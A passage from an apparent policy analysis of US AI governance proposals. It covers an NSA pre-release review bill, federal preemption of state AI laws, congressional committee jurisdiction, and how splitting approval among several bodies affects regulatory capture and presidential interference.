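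A rival bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine certain models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could generally release a model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but they could go ahead anyway if the government missed its deadline (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Customers might then assume that the NSA had cleared a model when the deadline had only expired. If Congress passed both bills, it would also have to settle who has the final say if the NSA clears a model that the Commerce Department considers dangerous.

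### States and committees

In the United States, the debate over centralisation is mostly about *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

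At a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard, because inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches for Congress to learn from. He also objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

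Keeping stronger state laws preserves a second enforcer, which is useful when federal officials have no clear law to apply or do not want to apply the one they have. But somebody has to decide which law is stronger. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a narrow set of incidents. If a federal law gave them 15 days to report a much wider set, each law would be stricter in one respect, and developers would have reason to argue in court over which was stronger.

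Congress has its own coordination problems. Sponsors of the June draft split it into separate bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even the FRONTIER Act went to two (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A select committee on AI might help, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

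A dispute over the chipmaker Nvidia shows what can happen without one. House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang*). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how advanced chips had reached China (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). His complaint was partisan, and it concerned export controls rather than AI safety. But if he is right, the people with the most relevant secret information could not use it to question Huang.

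### Capture and political control

Opponents of a strong single authority worry that companies would need to win over only one body, or that a president would need to control only one. Whether several bodies are safer depends on how many of them must approve a model. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of winning over any given body, independently of the others. If three bodies must all approve a model, the developer has a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous one through by winning them over. If it needs approval from only one of the three and can choose which, the chance rises to 27%, compared with 10% under a single authority.

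The bodies also must not all answer to the same politicians. Two agencies whose heads the president can dismiss offer little protection against the president. The order that stopped CAISI from publishing could have gone to a second executive agency on the same day, but not to California's Attorney General or Britain's AISI. One federal authority alongside state enforcement may therefore protect better against presidential interference than five federal agencies without state enforcement.

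Congress can also write coordination into law. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that this may insulate agencies from the president and make it less clear who is accountable. Shah treats this insulation as a potential problem for the presidency, but people who fear political interference with safety tests may welcome it. Unclear accountability is a problem on either view, because voters and courts need to know who made a bad decision.

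A weak oversight body can still be captured. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to enter has a reason to be polite, as METR and Redwood's investigators admitted about their own report. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure, but a more powerful body is also a more attractive target for capture.

The danger of capture is therefore a stronger argument against giving one body every function than against giving one body a clear duty to act. In an emergency, a single office that receives the report and can order a stop will usually act faster than a council. Testing and publication can stay with several bodies with different funders. Congress could, for example, give the Under Secretary the power to stop a model, require that copies of all test results go to an inspector general, and leave the states free to sue.
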